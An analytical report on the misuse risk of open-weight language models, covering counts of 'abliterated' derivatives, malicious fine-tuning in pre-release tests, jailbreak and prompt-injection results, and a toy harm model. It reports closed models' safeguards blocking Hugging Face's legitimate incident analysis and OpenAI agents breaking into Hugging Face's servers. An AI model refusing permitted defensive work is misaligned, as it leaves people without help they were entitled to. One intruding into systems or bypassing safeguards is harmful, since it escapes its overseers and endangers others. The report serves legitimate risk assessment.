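People who republish models without refusals usually advertise them as "uncensored" or "abliterated", a word that comes from a common way of removing refusals. Several sources have counted these derivatives, mostly on Hugging Face. One is a peer-reviewed study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025). Others are news reports, including Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the online publication Transformer, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Their totals differ widely:

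| Source | Date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Published October 2025 | Repositories of models with modified safeguards | 8,608 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged abliterated, uncensored or heretic | Over 6,500 |
| CBS News | Second half of 2026 | Search results for "abliterated" | Over 8,000 |
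| Tech Against Terrorism, reported by CBS News | Late September 2026 | Repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards | Over 29,000 |

Growth can't explain most of the differences, because the count from 2025 is larger than the one from July 2026. The definitions matter more. A tag is a label that the uploader chooses, and someone can leave it off and put the same claim in the model's name or description. Tech Against Terrorism included every repository that advertised a lack of safeguards, while WXXI News counted one method of removing them. ("Heretic", in Stokel-Walker's list, is the name of a tool that automates that method.)

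The figure of 29,000 can also count the same model more than once, because people often upload one model in several file formats or degrees of compression, and each upload may have its own repository. The figure is best read as the number of repositories that advertise a model without refusals, since a label doesn't prove that the refusals are gone. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* drew on 8,608 repositories but tested only 20 models.

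WXXI News reports that the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face grew from about 600 in 2024 to about 6,000 in May 2026. Modified copies of new models also appear online sooner. Tech Against Terrorism found that they took more than 24 days on average in 2024 and now take less than three, according to ENTER.CO. If a developer relies on refusals to keep ordinary users from getting harmful answers, that protection may last only a few days after release for a popular model.

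Most abliterated copies presumably come from instruction-tuned models, since a model has to refuse requests before anyone can remove its refusals. These counts therefore show how readily outsiders remove refusals, but not how soon they would produce a good instruction-tuned version if the developer had published only the base model.

Download figures are somewhat more direct evidence of use. The maker of a tool for removing refusals claimed that people had used it to create over 3,500 modified models, with 13 million downloads in total, according to the law firm Akerman's description of a *Financial Times* investigation. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model. Casper and colleagues reported more than 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, so the modified models together had about as many downloads as that one model gets in four months.

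The claim comes from someone with an interest in the tool's popularity. Even an accurate download total would not give the number of users, because one person can download the same model many times, and automated systems often do. Some users have legitimate purposes. WXXI News mentions cybersecurity research, catching criminals and police simulations of possible attacks.

### Known misuse and local use

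In the clearest example of extremist use in Tech Against Terrorism's report, a self-described National Socialist took a model without refusals, gave it a persona and sold access to the resulting chatbot for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi number codes. The chatbot answered questions about explosives and toxins when the organisation tested it. Tse and colleagues warned about this pattern, in which one person does the technical work for many. The case shows that someone offered the service, but not that a customer used it to prepare an attack.

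Apart from this chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models, according to CBS News. This finding probably refers to the modified models that the October report mostly covers, not to all AI systems, because the same organisation has recorded more than 30 public cases involving AI (Tech Against Terrorism, 2026). *Guardrails Under Test* describes these as real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, involving at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths.

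The death toll does not measure uplift either, since some of the attackers would have succeeded without AI. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) describes one case from the record, a car bomb that killed at least a dozen people in New Delhi in November 2025. A member of the group had researched the device on YouTube and with ChatGPT, which is a closed model, but it is unknown how much ChatGPT added to the videos.

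Evidence that criminals use open-weight models is mostly anecdotal. WXXI News reports that someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for Heretic. These examples are evidence of interest, but they don't establish that anyone completed a crime or that an open-weight model would have made the difference.

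Closed models may dominate the known cases partly because their misuse is easier to see. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News explains that this was possible partly because Anthropic oversees the system Claude runs on, whereas the developer of a downloaded model has no such oversight. Investigators may find traces of a downloaded model's use if they seize a suspect's computer, but *Guardrails Under Test* points out that arrests and prosecutions lag months or years behind the conduct and cover only cases that led to charges.

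A simple calculation shows how little a lack of known cases can prove. Suppose that each case of misuse has the same probability d of becoming public as a case involving an open-weight model, and that the cases are independent. If k cases have occurred, then:

probability that none is known = (1 − d)^k

If each case of misuse had a hypothetical 10% chance of being detected, there would be a 35% chance of detecting none of ten cases, but only a 0.5% chance of detecting none of fifty. Having no known cases would then be good evidence that there weren't fifty, but weak evidence that there weren't ten. If the detection rate were 1%, all fifty would usually go unnoticed.

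Detection also depends on the crime. After a mass-casualty attack, investigators would examine the attacker's devices and probably find the model, but after an ordinary fraud they may never identify the criminal. The lack of known cases is therefore more reassuring about completed terrorist attacks than about scams, and it is weak evidence about plans still under way. Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, treat the first major AI-enabled attack by cyber, biological or chemical means as still to come.

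*Guardrails Under Test* argues that terrorists will find modified open-weight models attractive. Terrorists have tended to choose technology that is cheap, accessible and easy to adapt, and a model run on private hardware has no account for a company to close. The argument is plausible, but the New Delhi group chose two of the most familiar services on the internet. Criminals who can get enough help from an ordinary chatbot, perhaps by claiming to be researchers, have less reason to look for a modified one.

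### Hugging Face's investigation with open-weight models

Removing or weakening refusals can also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards misclassified the analysis of the attack as an attempt to carry one out and blocked the work. The company used Chinese open-weight models instead.

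Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, told CBS News about the case in response to Tech Against Terrorism's report. He argued that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", because refusals can also block helpful uses. The case supports his point about refusals better than his point about abliterated models. CBS News describes the models as open-weight, not as versions with refusals removed, so the case shows that defenders may need a model that refuses less than the strictest closed ones, but not that they need one that refuses nothing.

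Hugging Face also has a strong interest in the conclusion, since it hosts the derivatives that Tech Against Terrorism wants public repositories to prohibit. But more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar case in a letter that July. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that open weights help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed that open-weight models make safeguards easier to develop and considered the opposite at least as likely.

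Closed providers could reduce the problem by giving verified security teams access with fewer restrictions. But a victim would need that access before an attack or within hours of it, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can use open-weight models.

Publishing only base models would have served Hugging Face poorly. A company responding to a break-in has little time to tune a model, so it needs one that can already follow detailed requests, whereas someone planning a crime can often wait for another person to do the tuning.

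## Risk assessments of particular releases

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights before anyone can misuse them, so it relies on tests of the finished model. These assessments are best read as case reports, since each covers one model at one time, and the developer often runs the tests, chooses the comparison models and makes the release decision. The results also depend heavily on whether the testers first removed the model's refusals.

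### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Other developers had estimated the harm from their open-weight models by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) considered this a key flaw, since a determined attacker would fine-tune the model first. They therefore built the kind of fine-tuned versions such an attacker would make.

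OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) assesses whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Under OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without the model.

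Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computation, who could collect specialised data and run reinforcement learning but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training tools, which few real attackers could match. Starting from a nearly final gpt-oss-120b, they compared these versions:

- The ordinary model, with its refusals intact.
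- A helpful-only variant. Further reinforcement learning brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero, and it could keep its scores on general tests.
- A biology version, which had the same training against refusals and also practised biology questions with a web browser. Some of the practice was in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill at which the model had been furthest behind human experts.
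- A cybersecurity version, which practised on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind set in competitions. It had a command line and a browser, and the researchers blocked websites that carried the solutions.

The extra training greatly raised scores on some biology tests. Human experts score about 20% on a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The ordinary model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the biology version scored higher than the experts. The biology version still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

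Wallace and colleagues then compared the biology version with a helpful-only variant of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The biology version scored one point higher on one of the four main tests and lower on the others. It generally outperformed the other open-weight models tested, including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but at least one of them came close on three tests. Its lead was statistically significant only on a new test about troubleshooting experiments. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average across these, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

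The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, where a model had to carry out many steps in sequence, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Removing refusals could not help because the ordinary model had never refused these tasks. Repeated attempts helped more, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

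OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High capability level in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small, and their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The comparisons are biased in opposite directions. The helpful-only o3, which nobody outside OpenAI could use, stood in for what an attacker might get from the public o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into innocent parts. This probably overstates what was already available, which makes the release look safer. The researchers did not maliciously fine-tune the other open-weight models, so that comparison understates what attackers could already do with them and makes the release look riskier. The claim about marginal risk rests mainly on the open-weight comparison, so it is probably cautious in that respect.

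The claim about absolute capability is less certain. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not try restoring the biological text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They doubted that restoring it would help quickly, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that filtering.

### Thinking Machines' Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines followed a similar procedure for two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and described it in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026. Its own tests covered dangerous knowledge and skills in weapons and hacking, a broad range of harmful requests, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The company paired the prompts in that last set with harmless prompts that looked similar, so a model could not do well by refusing everything.

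Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling:

| Tester | Subject |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Vulnerable users, including self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no capability in Inkling that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Where they looked at safeguards, they did not find Inkling's to be meaningfully weaker than those of other open-weight models.

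The company also fine-tuned helpful-only variants of both models and ran its tests of weapons knowledge and hacking on them. These variants also performed comparably to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed, and it went ahead with the release.

Thinking Machines describes its test as a study of worst-case capabilities, but it was less demanding than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines trained the variants to comply, whereas OpenAI also trained its model to be better at biology and hacking. The difference may not matter much, since Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their biology gains to removing refusals and adding the browser. Thinking Machines published its conclusions without scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close the results it called "comparable" were.

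The more original part of the assessment is its list of risk factors. Thinking Machines holds that a model can be unsafe to release even without new dangerous capabilities, so it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customisation, or handling of images and sound would make existing capabilities meaningfully easier to use. Instruction following fits under accessibility because it affects how much a person can get from a model with a plain request.

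The company's answer on this point is weak, though. It argues that neither model meaningfully broadens access to dangerous capabilities because people can already download models that are as strong or stronger. This argument ignores how easily people can run each model. If an existing model needs eight expensive processors and an equally strong new one runs on a laptop, the new model broadens access a great deal. To show that its models don't do this, the company would have to compare them with models that cost about the same to run and need about the same skill.

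### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and several outside groups tested it within weeks. The most detailed account is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, both overall and in cybersecurity. Z.AI had reported scores for coding but none for hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to prompt injection.

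CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran the model on its own servers, and compared it with leading closed models whose external safeguards the testers had switched off. On ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, and the score is the share of possible stages they reach. The CTF-Archive score is the share of hacking puzzles they solve.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
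|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 was well behind these models, but CAISI considered it similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only four months earlier. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports strong technical skill. The model did better on bounded tasks than on long attack scenarios or open-ended searches for flaws in real systems.

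Reports on GLM-5.2's refusals seem to conflict. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But CAISI found that it refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added published jailbreaks. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models tested.

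The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 responds more to how a request is worded than to what it would achieve. If so, the finding that it refused none of SaferAI's tasks would not hold for every harmful request. A malicious user could avoid many refusals by leaving out the motive. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on misuse because it did not test a version without refusals.

GLM-5.3 followed two months later, and this time Z.AI staged the release, giving vetted security partners access first. On 14 August the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, and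 that decision, made well before the question of release arose, mattered most to this risk.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the release of GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this warning with a joint test of another open-weight model, Kimi K3, by the American and British AI institutes. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. OpenAI competes with Z.AI, so Brockman's warning is not disinterested, but Kimi K3's results are also weak evidence about a model specially trained to find flaws.

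Later evidence on GLM-5.3 itself is more worrying. When developers fix a security flaw, the corrected code is sometimes public before users receive the update. A report from October 2026, summarised on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000. This doesn't establish the model's marginal risk, which depends on whether other available models could do the same for a similar price.

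The finding also shows that a short delay can achieve little. Two weeks of early access lets defenders find and repair existing flaws. But every new fix can expose users to a new attack until they install it, so defenders would need to distribute updates faster for as long as the model is in use.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI turns this kind of decision into three zones. Tse and colleagues define them by the risk that remains after the developer has taken precautions:

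- Green means that the risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model as released and for modified copies, including those without refusals. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and some monitoring afterwards.
- Yellow means that the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards from the developer and hosting platforms. The developer restricts or stages access, for example through an API or to vetted researchers.
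- Red means that the model has crossed a line the framework treats as unacceptable, in a field such as biological weapons or hacking. The developer suspends the release and re-evaluates.

Tse and colleagues give no formula for assigning a model to a zone. They recommend that developers weigh where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. To assess capability, developers should estimate, as OpenAI tried to, what a well-resourced actor could get the model to do by fine-tuning it. They also recommend stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot add controls after release.

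This makes yellow an unstable category for a model whose weights will eventually be public, because its safeguards depend mostly on controlling access, and that control ends with publication. GLM-5.3's staged access fits yellow, but under the framework Z.AI should have published the weights only if the model had become green. That would require new evidence that the danger was smaller than it had seemed, or that defenders had caught up. Tse and colleagues present the release as a practical example of staging, but some of them work for Z.AI, and they give no results from the partners' tests that would let outsiders check their account.

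Thinking Machines also recommends widening access in stages, but acknowledges that it has not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. It proposes letting customers fine-tune models on the provider's servers as a stage between an ordinary API and open weights. Thinking Machines runs such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in that recommendation.

### How rare careful assessments are

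Most developers of open-weight models appear to do much less than OpenAI or Thinking Machines did. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined 37 families of models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that existing evaluation methods, largely designed for closed models, do not account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four evaluation approaches, and found that only one family met all four and most met none.

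The reviewers wrote the standard themselves, and one of them, Stephen Casper, is also the lead author of the paper on open technical problems that calls for tests of modified models. A count of families also gives a weak model the same weight as a leading one, and light testing may be reasonable for a model that is far behind the others. Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone assessing marginal risk, because a developer needs to know what attackers can already do with other open-weight models. If those models' developers have not tested modified versions, it has to run the tests itself or assess the risk without them. OpenAI lacked the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model, and few other developers have as much capacity as OpenAI.

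### No base model in the comparisons

The three best-documented assessments all started from an instruction-tuned model:

| Release | Versions tested | Compared with | Testers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Ordinary, helpful-only, and trained further for biology or hacking | o3, three open-weight models and human experts | OpenAI, with SecureBio | Weights published |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small | Ordinary and helpful-only | Existing open-weight models | Thinking Machines and four outside organisations | Weights published |
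| GLM-5.2 | Ordinary | American and Chinese models | CAISI | None, as the weights were already public |

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and CAISI did not test a base model alongside the tuned one or measure instruction following as a separate source of risk. Wallace and colleagues use "base gpt-oss" to mean the model before their own fine-tuning. It had already learned to reason, refuse and use a browser. These assessments therefore cannot show whether releasing only a base model would have been safer.

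In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Wallace and colleagues found that most of the model's failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, made errors in using its tools, abandoned promising approaches too soon and sometimes failed to follow instructions, for example by making too little use of hints. Better instruction following might therefore have made it more dangerous. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in the general skills needed for long tasks, so a base model without that training would presumably have failed more often.

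The same experiments offer some evidence on how easily an outsider could supply the missing skills. The researchers trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and its scores did not improve. Copying a stronger model's answers had worked well for teaching Alpaca to handle everyday requests, so the failure suggests that long tasks are harder to teach this way. This evidence is weak, however, because gpt-oss was already well trained and had less to gain than a base model would.

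A developer could find out whether withholding the tuned version of its own model would reduce risk. It would train the base and tuned versions further on the same budget, both to remove refusals and to improve their skill in a dangerous field, and then compare them on long tasks. If the base version caught up cheaply, withholding the tuned version would achieve little. If it stayed far behind even with a budget of a million dollars, publishing only the base version would be a safeguard against all but the richest attackers. The developer already has both versions, so the main cost is an extra training run.

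Tse and colleagues recommend that developers re-test a model after any material change in its training methods, tool use or method of release. Instruction tuning can change all three, so a developer that had assessed and published a base model could not rely on that assessment when publishing the tuned version.

CAISI measured one danger of following instructions too readily by hiding an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that GLM-5.2 was handling as an assistant. It used the most effective of 31 published attacks, and none succeeded. The model also withstood automatically developed attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American models. These results are useful to a company that wants an assistant, but they don't show how the model responds to a user who gives it harmful instructions directly.

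### A baseline that keeps rising

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases partly by pointing to models that were already public. By early 2025 this had become the standard approach, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right way to evaluate openness. The objection, mentioned earlier, is that small increases accumulate. Suppose that every developer may exceed the best existing open-weight model by at most m points on a test of dangerous capability. If the best model now scores S₀, the best score after n releases can be as high as:

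Sₙ = S₀ + n × m

If the starting score were 40 and each release could add 4 points (both invented numbers), ten releases could raise the score to 80 without breaking the rule. An allowance of 4 points is realistic, since OpenAI's modified model beat DeepSeek R1 by 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. Measurement error makes the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their results are uncertain by several points, so a real increase of that size may be mistaken for no increase.

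A finding of "no worse than existing open models" allowed for a considerably more capable model in 2026 than in 2025. When gpt-oss was released in August 2025, the existing open models included DeepSeek R1 and its contemporaries. When Thinking Machines described its assessment of Inkling a year later, they included GLM-5.2. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

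Developers can reasonably reply that withholding a weaker model protects almost nobody if a stronger one is already available for download, however the stronger one became public. This argument holds for Inkling if Thinking Machines' tests are accurate and Inkling is no easier to use, but it doesn't hold for the developer of the strongest open-weight model, whose release raises the baseline for everyone else. GLM-5.2 was probably that model, yet its developer published no safety results like those Thinking Machines gathered for its weaker model. When developers judge releases only by marginal risk, the least careful of the leading developers sets the standard for the rest.

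Wallace and colleagues raise this objection themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI's question about High capability addresses absolute risk, because a model that reached High would fail regardless of how many similar models were already public. In the invented example, a fixed limit of 60 would have stopped the series after five releases. But OpenAI defines High in biology by the help a novice would not otherwise have, which is also a comparison. The limit stays fixed only if the model is compared with the tools available at a fixed date. If the comparison includes whatever models are public at the time, the limit rises as more capable models are released.

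Comparing each new model with the best open-weight model of a year or two earlier would also expose slow growth, because three 4-point increases are much easier to detect together than separately. Tse and colleagues similarly suggest periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

These remedies bind only the developers that adopt them. Once one developer has published a model above the limit, others can argue, with some justification, that their own restraint would change little. Tse and colleagues accept that if a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the only measures left are those that hosting platforms, deployers and defenders can take.

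## Threat assumptions that change the release decision

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it described the attacker it was worried about, including the attacker's budget. But Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that assessments before release routinely leave such assumptions unstated, inconsistent or unsupported by evidence. He wants developers to write them down before testing, as medical researchers do with their plans for a trial. Assumptions about attackers also affect whether it is safer to publish a base model or an instruction-tuned one, as a small calculation can show.

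### A simple model of added harm

Divide the people who would misuse a model if they could into groups. The harm that a release adds is then:

added harm = sum over all groups of (N × Δa × q × L)

- N is the number of would-be misusers in the group.
- Δa is the rise in the share of them who have access to a capable model that complies with harmful requests.
- q is the extra chance that a person with such access causes harm.
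- L is the loss if that happens.

Under this model, releasing is the better choice when the benefits exceed this sum. All numbers in the following example are invented. L is 1, so the result is the expected number of extra harmful events.

| Group | Would-be misusers | Extra chance of harm | Reached by a base-only release | Reached by an instruction-tuned release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1,000 | 0.001 | 5% | 90% |
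| Skilled developers | 10 | 0.05 | 90% | 100% |

Base only: 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50

Instruction-tuned: 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.001 + 10 × 1.00 × 0.05 = 0.90 + 0.50 = 1.40

The 90% figure for ordinary users assumes that someone removes the tuned model's refusals and shares the result, which now happens within days for popular models. If someone also tunes the base model to comply, and that copy reaches 80% of ordinary users, the base-only release adds 0.80 + 0.45 = 1.25. If equally capable, compliant weights already reach 90% of ordinary users and all skilled developers, neither release adds anything.

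The difference between the two options matters more than either total. In the original example it is 0.90, so the developer should choose the instruction-tuned release over the base-only one if its additional benefits are worth more than 0.90, and not otherwise. Once the tuned copy of the base model spreads, this threshold falls to 0.15. Ordinary users account for 0.85 of the original 0.90, because skilled developers can use almost any model.

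### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption in the original example and leaves the rest alone. These inputs are invented too.

| Changed assumption | Base only adds | Instruction-tuned adds | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.40 | Base only, unless tuning brings large benefits |
| Nobody modifies the weights | 0.50 | 0.30 | Instruction-tuned, with refusal training |
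| A compliant copy of the base model spreads | 1.25 | 1.40 | Instruction-tuned, if tuning brings even small benefits |
| Ordinary users are ten times less likely to succeed | 0.46 | 0.59 | Instruction-tuned, if tuning brings modest benefits |
| Ordinary users are ten times more likely to succeed | 0.95 | 9.50 | Base only, or no release |
| Equal compliant weights are already available | 0 | 0 | Instruction-tuned |
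| Hardware keeps out nine in ten ordinary users | 0.46 | 0.59 | Instruction-tuned, if tuning brings modest benefits |
| Filtering cuts ordinary users' chance to a third | 0.47 | 0.80 | Instruction-tuned, if tuning brings moderate benefits |
| Both versions have learned from medical notes | 1.70 | 1.60 | No release until the notes are out |
| Only the tuned version has learned from them | 0.50 | 1.60 | Base only |
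| Defenders prevent 0.30 with the base model and 1.50 with the tuned one | 0.20 | −0.10 | Instruction-tuned |

### Modified weights and their spread

If attackers had to use models exactly as the developer published them, refusal training would limit misuse of the instruction-tuned model. Under the table's assumptions, jailbreaks would still get 10% of ordinary users and 40% of skilled developers past the refusals. The base model has few refusals, and a skilled person can get answers from it by supplying suitable context, so it would be the riskier release.

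This assumption is no longer realistic for a popular open-weight model. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. He is probably exaggerating about obscure models, but the counts of derivatives support his claim for well-known ones. Even the unmodified weights may offer less protection than the table assumes. After a week's work, Mindgard got Kimi 2.6, a powerful Chinese open-weight model, to produce dangerous material on weapons and terrorism without retraining it.

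The spread of tuned copies, by contrast, removes most of the reason to withhold the developer's own tuned version. Outsiders tuned Meta's LLaMA base models in 2023, often on data with few refusals, so a compliant copy can appear even if nobody sets out to make one. But such a copy may be much weaker than the developer's version at long tasks, and then it would not give ordinary users the same chance of causing harm.

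Delay also has some value. If the compliant copy takes three months to appear, the base-only release adds 1.06 on average over the first year instead of 1.25. Whether this reduction justifies the inconvenience to legitimate users depends on whether anyone uses the three months to prepare.

The clearest evidence that modified models can do serious harm comes from image generation. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A few people did the technical work, and many others used the results. Language models have no comparable record so far, but the image generators suggest that people who lack the skill to modify a model may still use modified weights.

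### Novices, experts and people in between

The case for withholding the tuned version is strongest if many novices could cause serious harm with a helpful model. If the model raises an ordinary user's chance of success by 0.01 instead of 0.001, the instruction-tuned release adds ten times as much risk as the base-only release. If the increase is 0.0001, the two releases add almost the same risk. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was too small to show which figure is closest to the true value.

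The example's two groups also mix different kinds of skill. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. A person can have a lot of one and little of another. For example, someone may know how to fine-tune a model or grow a cell culture, but not both.

Suppose there are also 20 people who want to misuse a model and have expert knowledge of a dangerous field but no skill with AI, and that access raises each person's chance of causing harm by 0.02. They gain access at the same rates as ordinary users, 5% under the base-only release and 90% under the tuned release. The totals become 0.52 and 1.76. The argument that experts can use a base model anyway applies only to experts in AI. Instruction tuning might therefore matter most for people who know what to ask and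 can judge the answer, but who need a model that works without preparation.

State programmes and other well-resourced groups can hire both kinds of expert, so the choice between base and tuned weights hardly matters for them, at least if they can train the skills the base model lacks. A developer mainly worried about such groups should ask whether to publish any weights at all.

### Equal models and expensive hardware

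Existing models reduce the added harm from releasing a new one only if they are as capable, compliant and easy to use. Compliance is the easiest of these conditions to meet. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a think-tank policy proposal, cites a 2025 test by the US government's CAISI in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. If people already have a capable model on their computers that complies this readily, refusal training in a new model of equal ability adds very little protection.

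Suppose everyone the new instruction-tuned release would reach already has a weaker model that gives them half the extra chance of harm that the new one would. The new release then adds harm by giving them a more capable model. A base-only release adds 0.25 and an instruction-tuned release adds 0.70, half the original figures. A developer about to publish the strongest open-weight model is in roughly this position, because no equal open-weight model is already available.

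Hardware requirements, like novices' low chances of success, reduce how much ordinary users contribute to the risk. Most people cannot run a model that needs eight expensive processors, whether or not it follows instructions, so withholding the tuned version mainly inconveniences companies that could afford to run it.

People can rent the hardware to run a large model. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* advertises one-click deployment of Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters, on rented machines. Thinking Machines also published the weights in compressed formats that take less memory. Renting leaves an account and a payment record, and the host can refuse to run copies that lack safeguards. Hosts therefore have some power to prevent misuse when the hardware is too expensive to buy, but not when a model is small enough to run on a laptop.

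### Missing knowledge and private records

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Effective Altruism Forum, 2025) includes a guess that removing dangerous virology from a model might cut the risk of bioterrorism by a factor of two or three. If this filtering cut everyone's chance to a third, the instruction-tuned release would add 0.47, slightly less than an unfiltered base model would. Filtering would then achieve more than withholding the tuned version, and it would still work after someone removed the model's refusals.

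The table uses a less favourable assumption, that filtering helps only against ordinary users because skilled people can supply the missing documents. Under this assumption, the filtered tuned model adds 0.80, which is worse than an unfiltered base model that stays awkward to use, but clearly better than an unfiltered one that somebody has tuned and shared.

The value of filtering also depends on the threat. Thinking Machines suggests that much biological knowledge rests on specific findings, such as protocols and the conditions under which they work, which a model learns from particular documents. The company acknowledges that a capable model might work out some of the removed information. Filtering would probably not change the release decision much for hacking, where attack and defence draw on the same knowledge.

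Private records need a separate term in the sum, because the people harmed are those in the data and the attacker needs no dangerous knowledge. For example, a hospital group might train a model on medical notes and want to publish it. If the notes were in the pretraining data, both the base and tuned versions contain them, and they are probably easier to extract from the base version. The table uses assumed extraction terms of 1.20 for the base model and 0.20 for the tuned one, which reverse their order. But further fine-tuning can recover some of the text that a tuned model no longer readily reproduces, so 0.20 may be too low.

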